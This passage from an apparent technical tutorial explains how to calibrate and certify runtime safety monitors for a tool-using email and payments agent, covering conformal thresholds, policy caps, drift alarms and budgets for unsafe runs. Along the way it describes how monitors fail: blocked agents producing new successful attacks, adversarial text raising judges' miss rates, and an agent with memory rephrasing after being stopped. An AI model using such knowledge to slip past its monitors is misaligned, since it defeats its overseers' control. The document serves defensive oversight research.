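The 3B monitor stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's actions. In the office tasks, where no attack ever succeeded, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B monitor was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups.

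To look for feedback, Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups where attacks could succeed and compared outcomes case by case. With the 3B monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only when the monitor was off and five succeeded only when it was on. Those five were more than half of the nine that got past it. With the 7B monitor, the figures were 29 and 22, so it seems to have caused almost as many successful attacks as it prevented. Replaying a threshold over unmonitored logs cannot show attacks caused by blocking, because in a replay a block can only remove attacks.

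Some of the new attacks that Ray takes as proof of feedback are probably noise. The same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the first unmonitored pass and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed with no monitor involved. In the travel tasks, the 7B monitor blocked nothing, yet nine attacks succeeded instead of eight and the agent completed 13 tasks instead of 15. Comparing two unmonitored passes case by case would show how many of the 22 new attacks need an explanation other than noise. Ray's main advice, which holds either way, is that reports on a blocking monitor should compare the same tasks run with and without it, and state whether the agent can see that its action was blocked.

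### Calibrating with the monitor switched on

A team that wants to block an action and let the agent continue should therefore collect its calibration runs with the monitor on and sending the agent the same messages as in deployment. Claude Code's classifier, for example, gives the agent a reason for each block, and changing the wording of that reason could change what the agent does next.

Because blocking an action changes what the agent does next, the runs depend on the threshold λ. Runs collected at λ = 0.5 show what the agent does when the monitor blocks every action scoring above 0.5. A monitor set to 0.6 would block less and lead to different runs, so the team can no longer collect one set of runs and use it to pick any threshold.

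The team can, however, test one threshold at a time. Suppose it runs the assistant 200 times in a sandbox with λ at 0.4 and counts the runs in which a violation takes effect. If there are at most four, the binomial calculation from the PAC rule shows with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe runs is at most 5%. The team can then try 0.5 with 200 new runs, then 0.6, and so on, stopping at the first threshold that fails and keeping the last one that passed. As in the earlier test of candidate thresholds in a fixed order, the chance of choosing an unacceptable threshold is at most 5% across all the tests. The runs must be independent and resemble those in deployment, but the team doesn't need a theory of how the agent reacts.

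False alarms are harder to count with the monitor on, because nobody sees how an interrupted run would have ended. People have to decide whether the blocked action itself broke a rule. This works for an email containing personal data, but less well when a monitor stops runs because they seem likely to end in a useless answer. Counting false alarms for that kind of monitor also requires unmonitored runs.

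### When the agent itself changes

An agent can also change the mix of data it produces when there is no monitor. Suppose the email assistant keeps notes on which emails got quick replies, and gradually starts quoting more of the earlier correspondence. The chance that any particular email breaks a rule stays the same, but the assistant writes more emails of the kinds that are more likely to break one.

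Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, call this multistep feedback covariate shift. Let $X$ be an action together with its context, $Y$ its outcome, and $Z$ the pair of both. The first $n$ pairs are independent draws from one distribution. After that,

$$(X_{n+t}, Y_{n+t}) \sim P^{(t)}_{X;\,Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+t-1}} \times P_{Y\mid X}.$$

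The distribution of $X$, the action and its context, may change at every step in response to all earlier data, but $P_{Y\mid X}$, the probability of each outcome given $X$, stays fixed. In ordinary covariate shift, by contrast, the new distribution of $X$ doesn't depend on the earlier data.

The paper proves that conformal guarantees can extend to data like these. Without exchangeability, the next run is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking, but one can calculate the unequal chances by adding up the probabilities of all possible orderings of the data. This requires knowing the probability of every ordering, and 19 calibration runs plus one new run already have 2.4 quintillion orderings. The theorem is therefore useful mainly where a special structure simplifies the sum, such as when an agent has access to the probabilities of its own actions.

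### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each context. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy $\pi_1$, which should perform better but is untested. The method uses data from the safe policy to set how much of the new policy's behaviour to allow.

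Suppose the email assistant's risky actions, such as quoting an old thread, break a rule 20% of the time, and its ordinary actions break one 1% of the time. The safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time, so its risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. The new policy takes a risky action 50% of the time, which raises the risk to 10.5%.

The team can estimate the second figure without ever running the new policy, because

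$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\text{loss}\right].$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of action $a$ in context $x$. Here it is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the risky action and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the ordinary one. Each risky action in the old data therefore counts five times, and each ordinary one counts as a little more than half an action.

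Conformal Policy Control then caps the ratio at a number β:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).$$

With β at 2, the risky action gets a weight of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the ordinary one keeps its 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives the risky action a probability of 28.6%. Other caps give:

| Cap β | Share of risky actions | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 10.0% | 2.9% |
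| 1 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 1.33 | 21.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 10.5% |

A team that tolerates a 5% risk and knows the violation rates would choose a cap of 1.33. In practice, it has to learn these rates from data. Suppose it has data on 1,000 actions by the safe policy. The 100 risky actions included 20 violations, and the 900 ordinary ones included nine. The method starts with the smallest cap and increases it as long as the weighted share of violations stays within α. As in conformal risk control, it counts the next action as a violation, and it gives that action the largest possible weight. This lowers the cap to about 1.25 and the true risk to 4.8%.

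Simply estimating the risk of several new policies and choosing the boldest that looks safe would be biased, because the choice favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. The guarantee for Conformal Policy Control accounts for the choice. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With α at 5%, $B$ at 1 and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the bound is 5.95%.

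The agent can use rejection sampling to follow the capped policy without computing its probabilities for every possible action. It draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$; otherwise it draws again. With β at 1.33, it keeps every ordinary action and about 27% of the risky ones, so it needs 1.6 draws per action on average. For small caps, the agent can sample faster by drawing from the safe policy and keeping each action with probability $\min(1, \pi_1/(\beta\pi_0))$.

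### Losses that rise and fall

As the cap rises, the risk may first fall and then rise, because a new policy may use one dangerous action less and another more. The method therefore accepts a cap only if every smaller cap also passes, and it stops at the first failure.

Prinster and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary thresholds and test it on medical question answering, where they filter the claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers so that few of the remaining claims are false. Suppose an answer contains a true claim with a confidence of 0.5, a false one with 0.7 and a true one with 0.9. As the threshold rises, the share of remaining claims that are false goes from one third to one half and then to zero, so this loss isn't monotone. The new rule picks the least strict threshold that passes along with every stricter one. It kept the average share of false claims within every target and retained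 at least as many true claims as the rival methods, often many more.

The guarantee for thresholds requires the loss to change smoothly, which depends on an environment the team doesn't control. The cap provides this smoothness for policies, because a small change in β can change the policy's probabilities only slightly.

The tests of policy control used fairly loose targets. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for a simplified molecular design task in which some sequences are impossible to make. The share of impossible sequences soon rose above 80% without control but stayed near the chosen limit with it. Limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another test, an algorithm chose which data to learn from under a 20% limit on forbidden choices. It stayed within the limit on all three datasets and sometimes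 learned more accurate models than the uncontrolled version. In a third test, the method met a 40% limit at all three settings tried, while a standard constrained optimiser exceeded it.

These results are encouraging for exploration, where a failed attempt does little harm. They are weaker evidence for an assistant that must follow the rules in more than 95% of runs. The exact weights also take too much computation after several rounds of updates, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

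### Why tool-using agents are a harder case

The method requires the probability of each chosen action under both policies. An operator who rents a model through an API may not have access to these probabilities. If the model reasons before acting, even its developer can't easily calculate the probability of an action, because many chains of reasoning could lead to it. If the likelihood ratio is estimated instead, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

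The guarantee assumes that contexts keep coming from the same distribution, but the context at step 12 depends on what the agent did in the first 11 steps. The team could avoid this by treating the user's request as the context and the whole run as one action. The likelihood ratio of a run is then the product of the ratios at each step, since the tools' responses are equally likely under both policies and cancel out. If the new policy is 25% more likely to take each of 20 steps, the run's ratio is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. A cap of 2 would rule out most such runs, although no single step changed much. Rejection sampling would also have to discard complete runs, which is possible in a simulator but not after the assistant has sent real emails.

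A safe policy also provides no evidence about actions it never takes. If the old assistant could not delete files, we can't learn from its logs how dangerous deletion is, and no finite cap would allow the new assistant to delete them. The method can make familiar actions more frequent, but a new tool needs separate tests.

### Loosening a threshold in small steps

Testing thresholds one at a time requires a sandbox, since one of them may be unsafe. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to adjust the threshold during real use. Its example is a bank whose lending rule influences how applicants behave, but a monitor can influence an agent's behavior in the same way.

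The procedure starts with a threshold so strict that no violation can get through, then loosens it in rounds. In each round, the team collects labelled runs under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and moves to the loosest threshold λ for which

$$\hat R(\lambda) + c + \tau\,|\lambda - \lambda_{t-1}| \le \alpha.$$

Here $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the loss that λ would have had on those runs, $c$ allows for the limited sample, and the last term allows for the agent's reaction to the new threshold. The number τ must be at least the true sensitivity, which is how fast the distribution of losses shifts as the threshold moves.

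Suppose α is 10%, $c$ is 3%, τ is 0.5 and the current threshold is 0.30. A threshold of 0.36 would have let a violation through in 3% of the recorded runs, so the bound is 3% + 3% + 0.5 × 0.06, or 9%, which is below α. At 0.40, the recorded share is 4% and the bound is 12%, so the team has to stop at a lower threshold and collect new runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold along the way has a loss of at most α.

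Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit data with simulated applicants who improved their apparent risk score by up to 0.3 whenever that would get them approved. With 2,000 applicants per round, the procedure kept the error rate within the 30% limit whenever τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values. The researchers had programmed the applicants' reaction themselves, so they could check that the sensitivity was at most 1.38, but nobody has such a figure for a language-model agent. Moving a threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 might allow one frequent tool call that the monitor used to block, and so change the rest of every run that contains it.

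The procedure also needs a lot of data. With δ at 5% spread over 20 rounds, the paper's simplest bound requires about 3,700 labelled runs per round to get $c$ down to 3%. Its sharper bounds require fewer.

### Recalibrating a controller after each update

Robotics has a similar circular problem. A controller keeps a machine safe by leaving a margin for errors in its model of the machine. Engineers can calibrate this margin on recorded trajectories, but a new margin changes the controller, which leads the machine into new situations where the model's errors may be larger.

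*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The system must keep a quantity $x$ above zero. Its model predicts that a positive input raises $x$, but a positive input actually lowers it. The original controller always applies a negative input, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. Calibration on those runs finds a large model error and therefore sets a large safety margin. To meet that margin, the new controller applies a strong positive input, which drives $x$ below zero in every run.

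The paper's remedy is to enlarge the margin before each update by as much as the update could increase the model error. If $q_j$ is the calibrated error under the current controller, the next margin must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|,$$

where κ limits how much the error can change per unit of change in the margin. With a current margin of 1.0, a calibrated error of 0.8 and κ at 0.25, the smallest valid margin is 0.84. The engineers can't go straight to 0.8, because the new controller might cause slightly larger errors than the old one. They deploy 0.84, collect new trajectories and repeat. If κ is below one third, the margins settle close to a stable value. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) introduced the same approach for planning in an environment that reacts to the plan.

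The guarantee again depends on a sensitivity constant. Engineers can derive this constant for machines from smooth equations of motion, although it grows exponentially with the length of the run. A language-model agent has no such equations, and one changed word in a tool's response can lead to a completely different action.

### What an operator can do

Each method replaces exchangeability with some knowledge of how the system will react:

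| Method | What the team must know or have | Why an operator may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Policy Control | Action probabilities under the old and new policies, and a safe old policy | The provider may not reveal them, and hidden reasoning makes them hard to compute |
| Performative Risk Control | A limit on how fast losses change with the threshold, and labelled runs every round | One newly allowed call can redirect a whole run |
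| Iterative recalibration of controllers | A limit on how much model error each update can add | Text-based agents have no smooth equations of motion |
| Testing a fixed threshold with the monitor on | New labelled runs for each version of the agent | Labelling is expensive, and bad runs are rare |

For most operators of language-model agents, only the last method is practical today. It treats every combination of agent, monitor and threshold as a new system and measures it directly. This works if the agent stays the same between tests, but memory can change it. If the email assistant remembers that the monitor stopped it for quoting an old thread, it may phrase the next email differently, even in a separate run. Calibration on unmonitored runs is then unreliable even for a monitor that ends every run at its first alarm. The simplest solution is to reset the assistant's memory after each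 run. If users need it to remember, the team can freeze the memory at a fixed point, test the assistant that way and repeat the test before each update.

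## Keeping a certificate valid when models, tools and users change

Freezing the assistant's memory removes one source of change, but others are outside the team's control. The provider may replace the language model with a newer version, or a new department may start sending requests that nobody made during calibration. The next run no longer resembles the calibration runs, so the old error bound may not apply to it.

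### How much a bound loses

Total variation distance measures how far the new distribution of runs, $Q$, has moved from the old one, $P$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d = \max_E |Q(E)-P(E)|.$$

It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new runs have nothing in common. An alarm is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most $d$. The same is true of any loss $L$ between 0 and 1:

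$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\mathbb{E}_P[L] = \sum_z \bigl(Q(z)-P(z)\bigr)L(z) \;\le \sum_{z:\,Q(z)>P(z)} \bigl(Q(z)-P(z)\bigr) = d.$$

The inequality comes from dropping the runs that have become rarer and assigning all the others the largest possible loss, 1. It holds for any fixed threshold, so an average guarantee of α becomes α + $d$. A PAC guarantee of α also becomes α + $d$, still with probability at least 1 − δ.

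Suppose 4% of good runs now come from the new department and the rest are as before. Then $d$ is at most 0.04, and a 5% limit on false alarms becomes 9%. If every run from the new department sets off an alarm, the rate can reach 0.96 × 5% + 4% = 8.8%, which is close to that limit.

For a miss guarantee, $d$ has to compare old bad runs with new bad runs, because a small change over all runs can be a large change over bad runs. If 1% of runs are bad and only those change, the distance over all runs is at most 0.01, but the distance over bad runs can be 1 and the miss rate can rise from 5% to 100%.

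Small changes at each step also add up. Suppose that, after any given history, the distributions of the old and new systems' next steps are at most ε apart. Imagine the two systems running side by side, paired so that they take the same step as often as possible. While their histories agree, they take different steps with probability at most ε. Over $H$ steps, the probability that they ever separate, and therefore the distance between complete runs, is at most

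$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

With ε at 0.002, the distance can reach 0.04 over 20 steps, again enough to turn a 5% limit into 9%, and 0.33 over 200 steps. A spot check could easily miss such a change. If one step in 500 now comes out differently, a reviewer who examines 100 steps has an 82% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### Why a team can't measure the distance in full

The distance $d$ depends on every detail of a run's text. Two collections of 500 runs will hardly ever have a run in common, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1 even if nothing had changed. The team has to compare summaries instead, such as the number of tool calls. Summarizing can hide differences but can't add any, so the distance between summaries is at most $d$. A large distance between summaries therefore proves that something has changed, but $d$ can be large even when that distance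 is small. For example, an updated assistant might make exactly the same calls but write its emails in a style that the judge scores as more suspicious.

Whether a good run triggers a false alarm depends only on its highest score. To compare these scores, the team needs new runs that people have labelled as good, and with enough of those it could simply recalibrate.

### Weighting the calibration runs

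If the team knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can reweight the old runs to match. Suppose 160 of its 200 good calibration runs paid invoices and 40 searched old emails, but new requests are split evenly between the two. Each payment run then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each search run a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A weighted form of the conformal rule gives a valid average guarantee for the new mix, as long as the weights are correct and runs of each kind still behave as before.

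The cost is a smaller effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the effective sample size is 200²/312.5 = 128. The 40 search runs now carry half the total weight, so the set is only about as informative as 128 equally weighted runs.

*ToolChain-CRC* uses weights when nobody knows the ratios. It describes each run by a list of features $z$, which may cover the request, the retrieved evidence and the tool calls, and gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one:

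$$w_i \propto \exp\bigl(-\text{dist}(z_i, z)/h\bigr).$$

The number $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Similarity is not a probability ratio, so the guarantee requires another assumption, namely that the failure rate changes by at most $L$ for each unit by which the features have moved. If $W$ is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current ones, the rate of accepted failures is at most α + $LW$ with probability at least 1 − δ. For this to hold, the weighted failure rate in calibration must stay below α by a margin of

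$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds.

This margin can be larger than α. In the hardest earlier experiment, the weighted method met its 8% target with an effective sample size of about 321. Even with only ten candidate thresholds and δ at 5%, the margin would be 9.1 percentage points, so no threshold could satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the method's encouraging result.

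The team also has to estimate $L$ and $W$. In another stress test, *ToolChain-CRC* added the estimated drift penalty to the sampling margin, and the median total after the change was 67.5 percentage points. Adding that total to an 8% target leaves almost no guarantee. Accepted failures were 0.3%, but the system intervened on 97.7% of runs. The paper treats a large total as a warning to collect new calibration runs, which is sensible.

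Weighting also added little to whole-run calibration when the paper introduced the method's components one at a time. Weighting and the correction for effective sample size together reduced accepted failures from 0.4% to 0.2% but raised interventions from 87.0% to 90.4%.

### Thresholds that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, moves the threshold after each labelled outcome. A version for false alarms would use the rule

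$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the $t$-th good run set off an alarm and 0 otherwise. With α and the step size γ both at 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0475 and each good run without an alarm lowers it by 0.0025. Adding up the changes over $T$ good runs gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

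If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because no run triggers an alarm when the threshold is above 1 and every run does when it is below 0. The absolute value of the right-hand side is therefore at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. Over 1,000 good runs, the false alarm rate is within 2.1 percentage points of 5%, no matter how the agent, its tools or its users change.

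This guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it covers only the long-run average. The rule allows 400 good runs without an alarm, during which the threshold falls from 1 to 0, followed by 20 false alarms in a row. In a version that controls misses, such a burst would consist of missed violations. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that such adaptive methods can't guarantee a false alarm limit at every moment. An adaptive threshold therefore can't give an operator a bound for the next run.

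### Drift alarms across runs

A team can instead keep its threshold and test whether the calibration still applies. The betting tests that accumulate evidence within a run also work across runs, with one bet per run. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a drift alarm of this kind for deployed AI systems. It builds on a simpler test, which for the email assistant could work as follows:

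1. After each run, a person labels it 1 if it was bad and 0 if it was good. The judge's error is the gap between its score and this label.
2. The test ranks the new error among all earlier ones. The p-value is the share of errors, including the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If runs are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other.
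3. The gambler bets on the p-value before seeing it. One possible bet pays 1.5 − $p$ for every euro staked, so it makes money when errors are unusually large. Its average payoff is €1 if nothing has changed.
4. The gambler reinvests everything, and the test raises an alarm when €1 has grown to $c$. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening without drift is at most $1/c$.

If every run after a change has a p-value of about 0.1, the wealth grows by 40% per run and passes the alarm level of €100 after 14 runs. This alarm level limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%.

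The weakness of this test is that harmless changes also set it off. If the judge makes larger errors on searches than on payments, for example, a rise in the share of searches will eventually cause an alarm. WATCH therefore uses weights in the ranking:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{n+1}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_{n+1}\}\bigr).$$

Here $v_i$ is the judge's error on run $i$, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 for breaking ties, and the weights add up to 1. The simpler test gives every run a weight of $1/(n+1)$. WATCH uses ratios like those in the invoice example, which it estimates with a classifier trained to distinguish new requests from old ones. If the estimates are right, the p-values stay uniform despite the new mix, and no evidence accumulates. An alarm therefore means either that similar requests now lead to different errors or that the weights are wrong.

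A second test looks only at the requests. WATCH starts weighting when this test finds a change, and the two tests together give a rough diagnosis:

| Test on requests | Main test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Requests changed mildly, and the weights correct for it |
| Change | Alarm | Requests changed too much for the weights to correct |
| No change | Alarm | The same requests now lead to different results |

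The diagnosis can be wrong when two things change at once. If a new model version arrives in the same week as the new department, both tests may detect a change, and the team would wrongly attribute it to the requests alone.

The p-values are independent only if the order of earlier observations has no effect on the next one, though the next one may depend on which observations came before. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after a review of their theory using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 exposed a gap in the original theorem. An assistant influenced most by its latest runs would violate the condition.

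The experiments used tabular data and images. After a harmless change in medical spending data, the simpler test raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. For harmful changes, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with an earlier method that tests the error rate directly, limiting both to a 1% chance of a false alarm. The table shows how many observations after the change each method needed, on average, to detect it.

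| Data | WATCH | Direct test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was clearly faster, but it still needed more than 100 labelled outcomes, which is a lot for an agent. If the email assistant needed 150 and the team labelled ten runs a day, the alarm would come about two weeks after the change, and the threshold would have no guarantee in the meantime. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the calibration is still valid, since a small change can take much longer to detect.

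### Checking a learned model against events

Drift can also invalidate a forecasting model, such as the Markov chain of idle and risky states. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test such models by betting against their predictions. The model gives a range for each transition probability, and a bet is fair if its average payoff is at most €1 for every probability in the range.

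Suppose the model predicts that the assistant goes from idle to risky 10% to 30% of the time, but an update has raised the true figure to 40%. A bet that pays 4/3 of the stake for a move to risky and 6/7 otherwise is fair, because it breaks even at 30% and loses money below that. At 40%, it turns €1 into €20 after about 133 visits to the idle state. The test doesn't require exchangeable runs, or human labels as long as a program can tell which state the assistant is in.

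How quickly a betting-based monitor raises an alarm depends on whether it can pool evidence from similar situations when setting its bets. In one example, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells, and a wind that the model doesn't include keeps pushing it to the right. A monitor that learned separate odds for every cell took about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm. One that also used the cells' positions took about 350, because it could learn that the wind was the same everywhere. An ideal monitor that already knew the wind took 130.

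Kurečka and colleagues tested their method on 925 combinations of environment and model, with runs of 10,000 steps. The false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit in every case where the model was right. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the faulty-model runs that an ideal monitor detected, while two earlier methods missed 15.8% and 21.5%. The email assistant would need 500 full-length runs to produce 10,000 steps, so its monitor would have to carry evidence over from one run to the next.

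Cao and colleagues monitor a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state a danger value $B$. The value is never negative, is at least 1 in any unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the starting value. The forecast risk from the four-state chain is one such function. It starts at 5.9%, equals 1 in the unsafe state, and stays constant on average if the chain is right.

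A barrier learned from data may be wrong or become outdated. The monitor therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth at each step by

$$1 + b_t\,(B_{t+1}-B_t),$$

where the stake $b_t$ depends on how the danger value has moved recently and is never more than $1/B_t$, so the wealth can't become negative. A sustained rise in the danger value produces an alarm. The wealth starts again at €1 in each run, so the false alarm limit applies to a single run. Spreading a 5% limit over 100 runs leaves 0.05% for each and raises the alarm level from 20 to 2,000.

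In one experiment, a robot arm carried out three household tasks while the researchers introduced faults, such as rotating its movement commands. Stopping the arm when the alarm went off reduced the share of faulty runs in which it left its safe area from 46.11% to 10.56%. Some of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The alarm never went off in runs without a fault.

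However, this result used an alarm level that starts low and rises during the run. This detects faults sooner but weakens the false alarm guarantee from 10% to about 27%. With the constant level that keeps the 10% guarantee, 22.22% of the faulty runs were still unsafe.

### New versions need new calibration

A team that knows the agent's model has changed shouldn't wait for a drift alarm. Two model versions may produce hardly any identical runs, so $d$ could be close to 1, which would make the bound α + $d$ useless. Weighting by request doesn't help, because the same requests now lead to different runs. If the old requests still resemble what users ask for, the team can save some work by running the new version on them in a sandbox. But people have to label the new runs, since the old labels describe what the old version did.

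Replacing only the judge takes less work. A threshold of 0.8 means something different if the new judge scores every email 0.1 higher, but the agent's unmonitored behaviour hasn't changed. The team can therefore rescore the old labelled runs and calculate a new threshold without any new labels, as long as it didn't use those runs to develop the new judge.

Frequent recalibration also makes the PAC guarantee more likely to fail at least once. With δ at 5% and 12 independent calibrations a year, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its error limit could be as high as 46%. The team can keep that chance to at most 5% over the year by setting δ to 0.42% for each calibration, but this raises the minimum number of good runs per calibration from 59 to 107.

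### Late and missing labels

Adaptive thresholds and the main test in WATCH depend on each run being labeled good or bad soon after it ends. For the email assistant, that label may come only when a supplier complains weeks later, or never. If labels take three weeks, the drift alarm is at least three weeks late, and even a newly calibrated threshold reflects how the assistant behaved three weeks ago.

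Selective labelling is a worse problem than delayed labelling. If reviewers examine only the runs that set off an alarm, they never find a miss, and the monitor appears to catch every failure. The team should review a random sample of all runs. It can sample suspicious runs more often if it weights each labelled run by one divided by its chance of selection. A low-scoring run with a 1% chance of selection then counts as 100 runs, and such large weights reduce the effective sample size.

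The team can assume the worst about runs in the sample that nobody manages to label. To protect a false alarm guarantee, it counts an unlabelled run as good if the run would have triggered an alarm and leaves it out otherwise. With 200 labelled good runs and α at 5%, the conformal rule normally allows nine of them to trigger an alarm. If five unlabelled runs also score above the threshold, the rule allows only four of the labelled good runs to do so.

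Tests on requests or on transitions between states can detect some changes without labels. But they can't show that the judge has started to overlook a new way of phrasing personal data, because the requests, tool calls and scores may all look normal. Prinster and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that estimates the missing labels, but after a change, its estimates may be wrong for the same reason as the judge's scores.

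### Deliberate manipulation

Ordinary calibration runs don't represent someone who deliberately alters the text the judge reads. Ray assumes a limit on how much of that text an attacker can change. The robustness margin η is the largest increase in the miss rate for a single violation that such changes can cause, at any threshold. If the monitor was calibrated step by step for a target of α, then

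$$\Pr(\text{unsafe run}) \le \min(1,\; \alpha + H\eta).$$

With α at 5%, 20 steps and a margin of only 1%, the bound rises to 25%.

The team can restore the 5% bound by calibrating each step to α/$H$ − η instead of α/$H$, but only if η is below 0.25%. If η is 0.15%, the target for each step falls from 0.25% to 0.10%, and the minimum number of violating examples rises from 399 to 999. The stricter threshold also blocks more harmless actions.

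The margin must also be a proven upper limit, but testing particular manipulations gives only a lower limit. Ray found that one fixed alteration raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges at a threshold of 0.5, so a margin below 0.25% seems out of reach for judges like these.

A certificate based on an agent's past behaviour doesn't guarantee its later behaviour. However, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves that continued monitoring with permanent revocation limits the total number of violations above a reference rate to roughly the square root of the number of runs.

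## Assembling the parts into one certificate and checking it

Each method limits one source of failure. A certificate for the email and payments assistant has to combine these limits into one statement, such as "at most 5% of runs break any of the three rules". The order in which the components are added matters because any component that the assistant can detect changes the runs that later components have to handle.

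### Building the certificate in order

1. The team turns the transfer cap and the revocation rule into a shield, which also lets emails to approved addresses through without scoring them. The team lists the records the shield trusts: the payment ledger, the clock, the revocation flag and the approved list.
2. It runs the assistant 500 times in a sandbox with the shield on. The judge scores every email to an unapproved address but doesn't intervene. People then mark the first email in each run that leaks personal data.
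3. It sets the judge's threshold on these whole runs, for a monitor that ends a run at its first alarm. A run counts as unsafe if a leaking email goes out before the alarm.
4. It adds a second alarm, for evidence that accumulates over the run. This alarm also ends the run.
5. It freezes all of these components and starts a drift alarm across runs.

Ending a run can't break any of the three rules, so the second alarm needs no share of the budget for unsafe runs, though it may interrupt more good runs.

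### Splitting a 5% budget for unsafe runs

With the shield in place, the calibration set may still be unlucky, the judge may miss a leak, or conditions may have changed since calibration. If these have limits of δ, α and $d$, then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe run}) \le \delta + \alpha + d.$$

The union bound justifies each addition. If the calibration set was unlucky, which happens with probability at most δ, we count every run as unsafe. Otherwise, at most a share α of runs like the calibration runs are unsafe, and a change of total variation distance $d$ adds at most $d$. The team might divide its 5% like this:

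| Source of failure | Share | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Broken cap or revocation rule | 0% | A proof, if the trusted records are correct |
| Leak that the judge misses | 3% | 500 labelled runs |
| Unlucky calibration set | 1% | The binomial calculation |
| Drift | 1% | Mostly assumption |

With α at 3% and δ at 1%, the PAC rule lets at most six of the 500 runs leak before an alarm. If 40 of them would leak with no alarm, the monitor has to stop at least 34 in time. The zero in the first row is right only if the ledger is accurate. If the ledger is wrong in one run in 1,000, the team has to raise that row to 0.1% and cut the same amount from the other rows.

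The 1% budget for drift has weaker support than the 3%, which rests on 500 runs. A drift alarm can only shorten the time a large change goes unnoticed. Suppose the certificate covers 20,000 runs, reviewers label a random tenth of them, and a change raises the unsafe rate from 3% to 20%. If the alarm needs 150 labelled runs to detect the change, about 1,500 runs will pass first, and about 255 more of them will be unsafe than if the rate had stayed at 3%. That is 1.3% of the 20,000 runs, which exceeds the drift budget. Labelling a fifth of the runs would reduce this to 0.6%. A smaller change would do less damage per run but take longer to detect, so the drift budget always depends partly on a judgement about which changes are plausible.

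### A separate budget for false alarms

Good runs need their own budget, which might also be 5%. The team could limit the judge's false alarms to 3% of good runs and the second alarm's to 1%, and allow each limit a 0.5% chance of failing. Confirming the 1% limit would then take at least 528 good runs. Treating both alarms as one monitor requires fewer runs. With a joint limit of 4% and a 1% chance of failing, 113 new good runs without any alarm are enough, provided the team fixed both alarm levels before looking at those runs.

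The drift alarm has a separate false-alarm limit, such as a 1% chance of ever going off without drift, because a false alarm suspends the whole service instead of one run.

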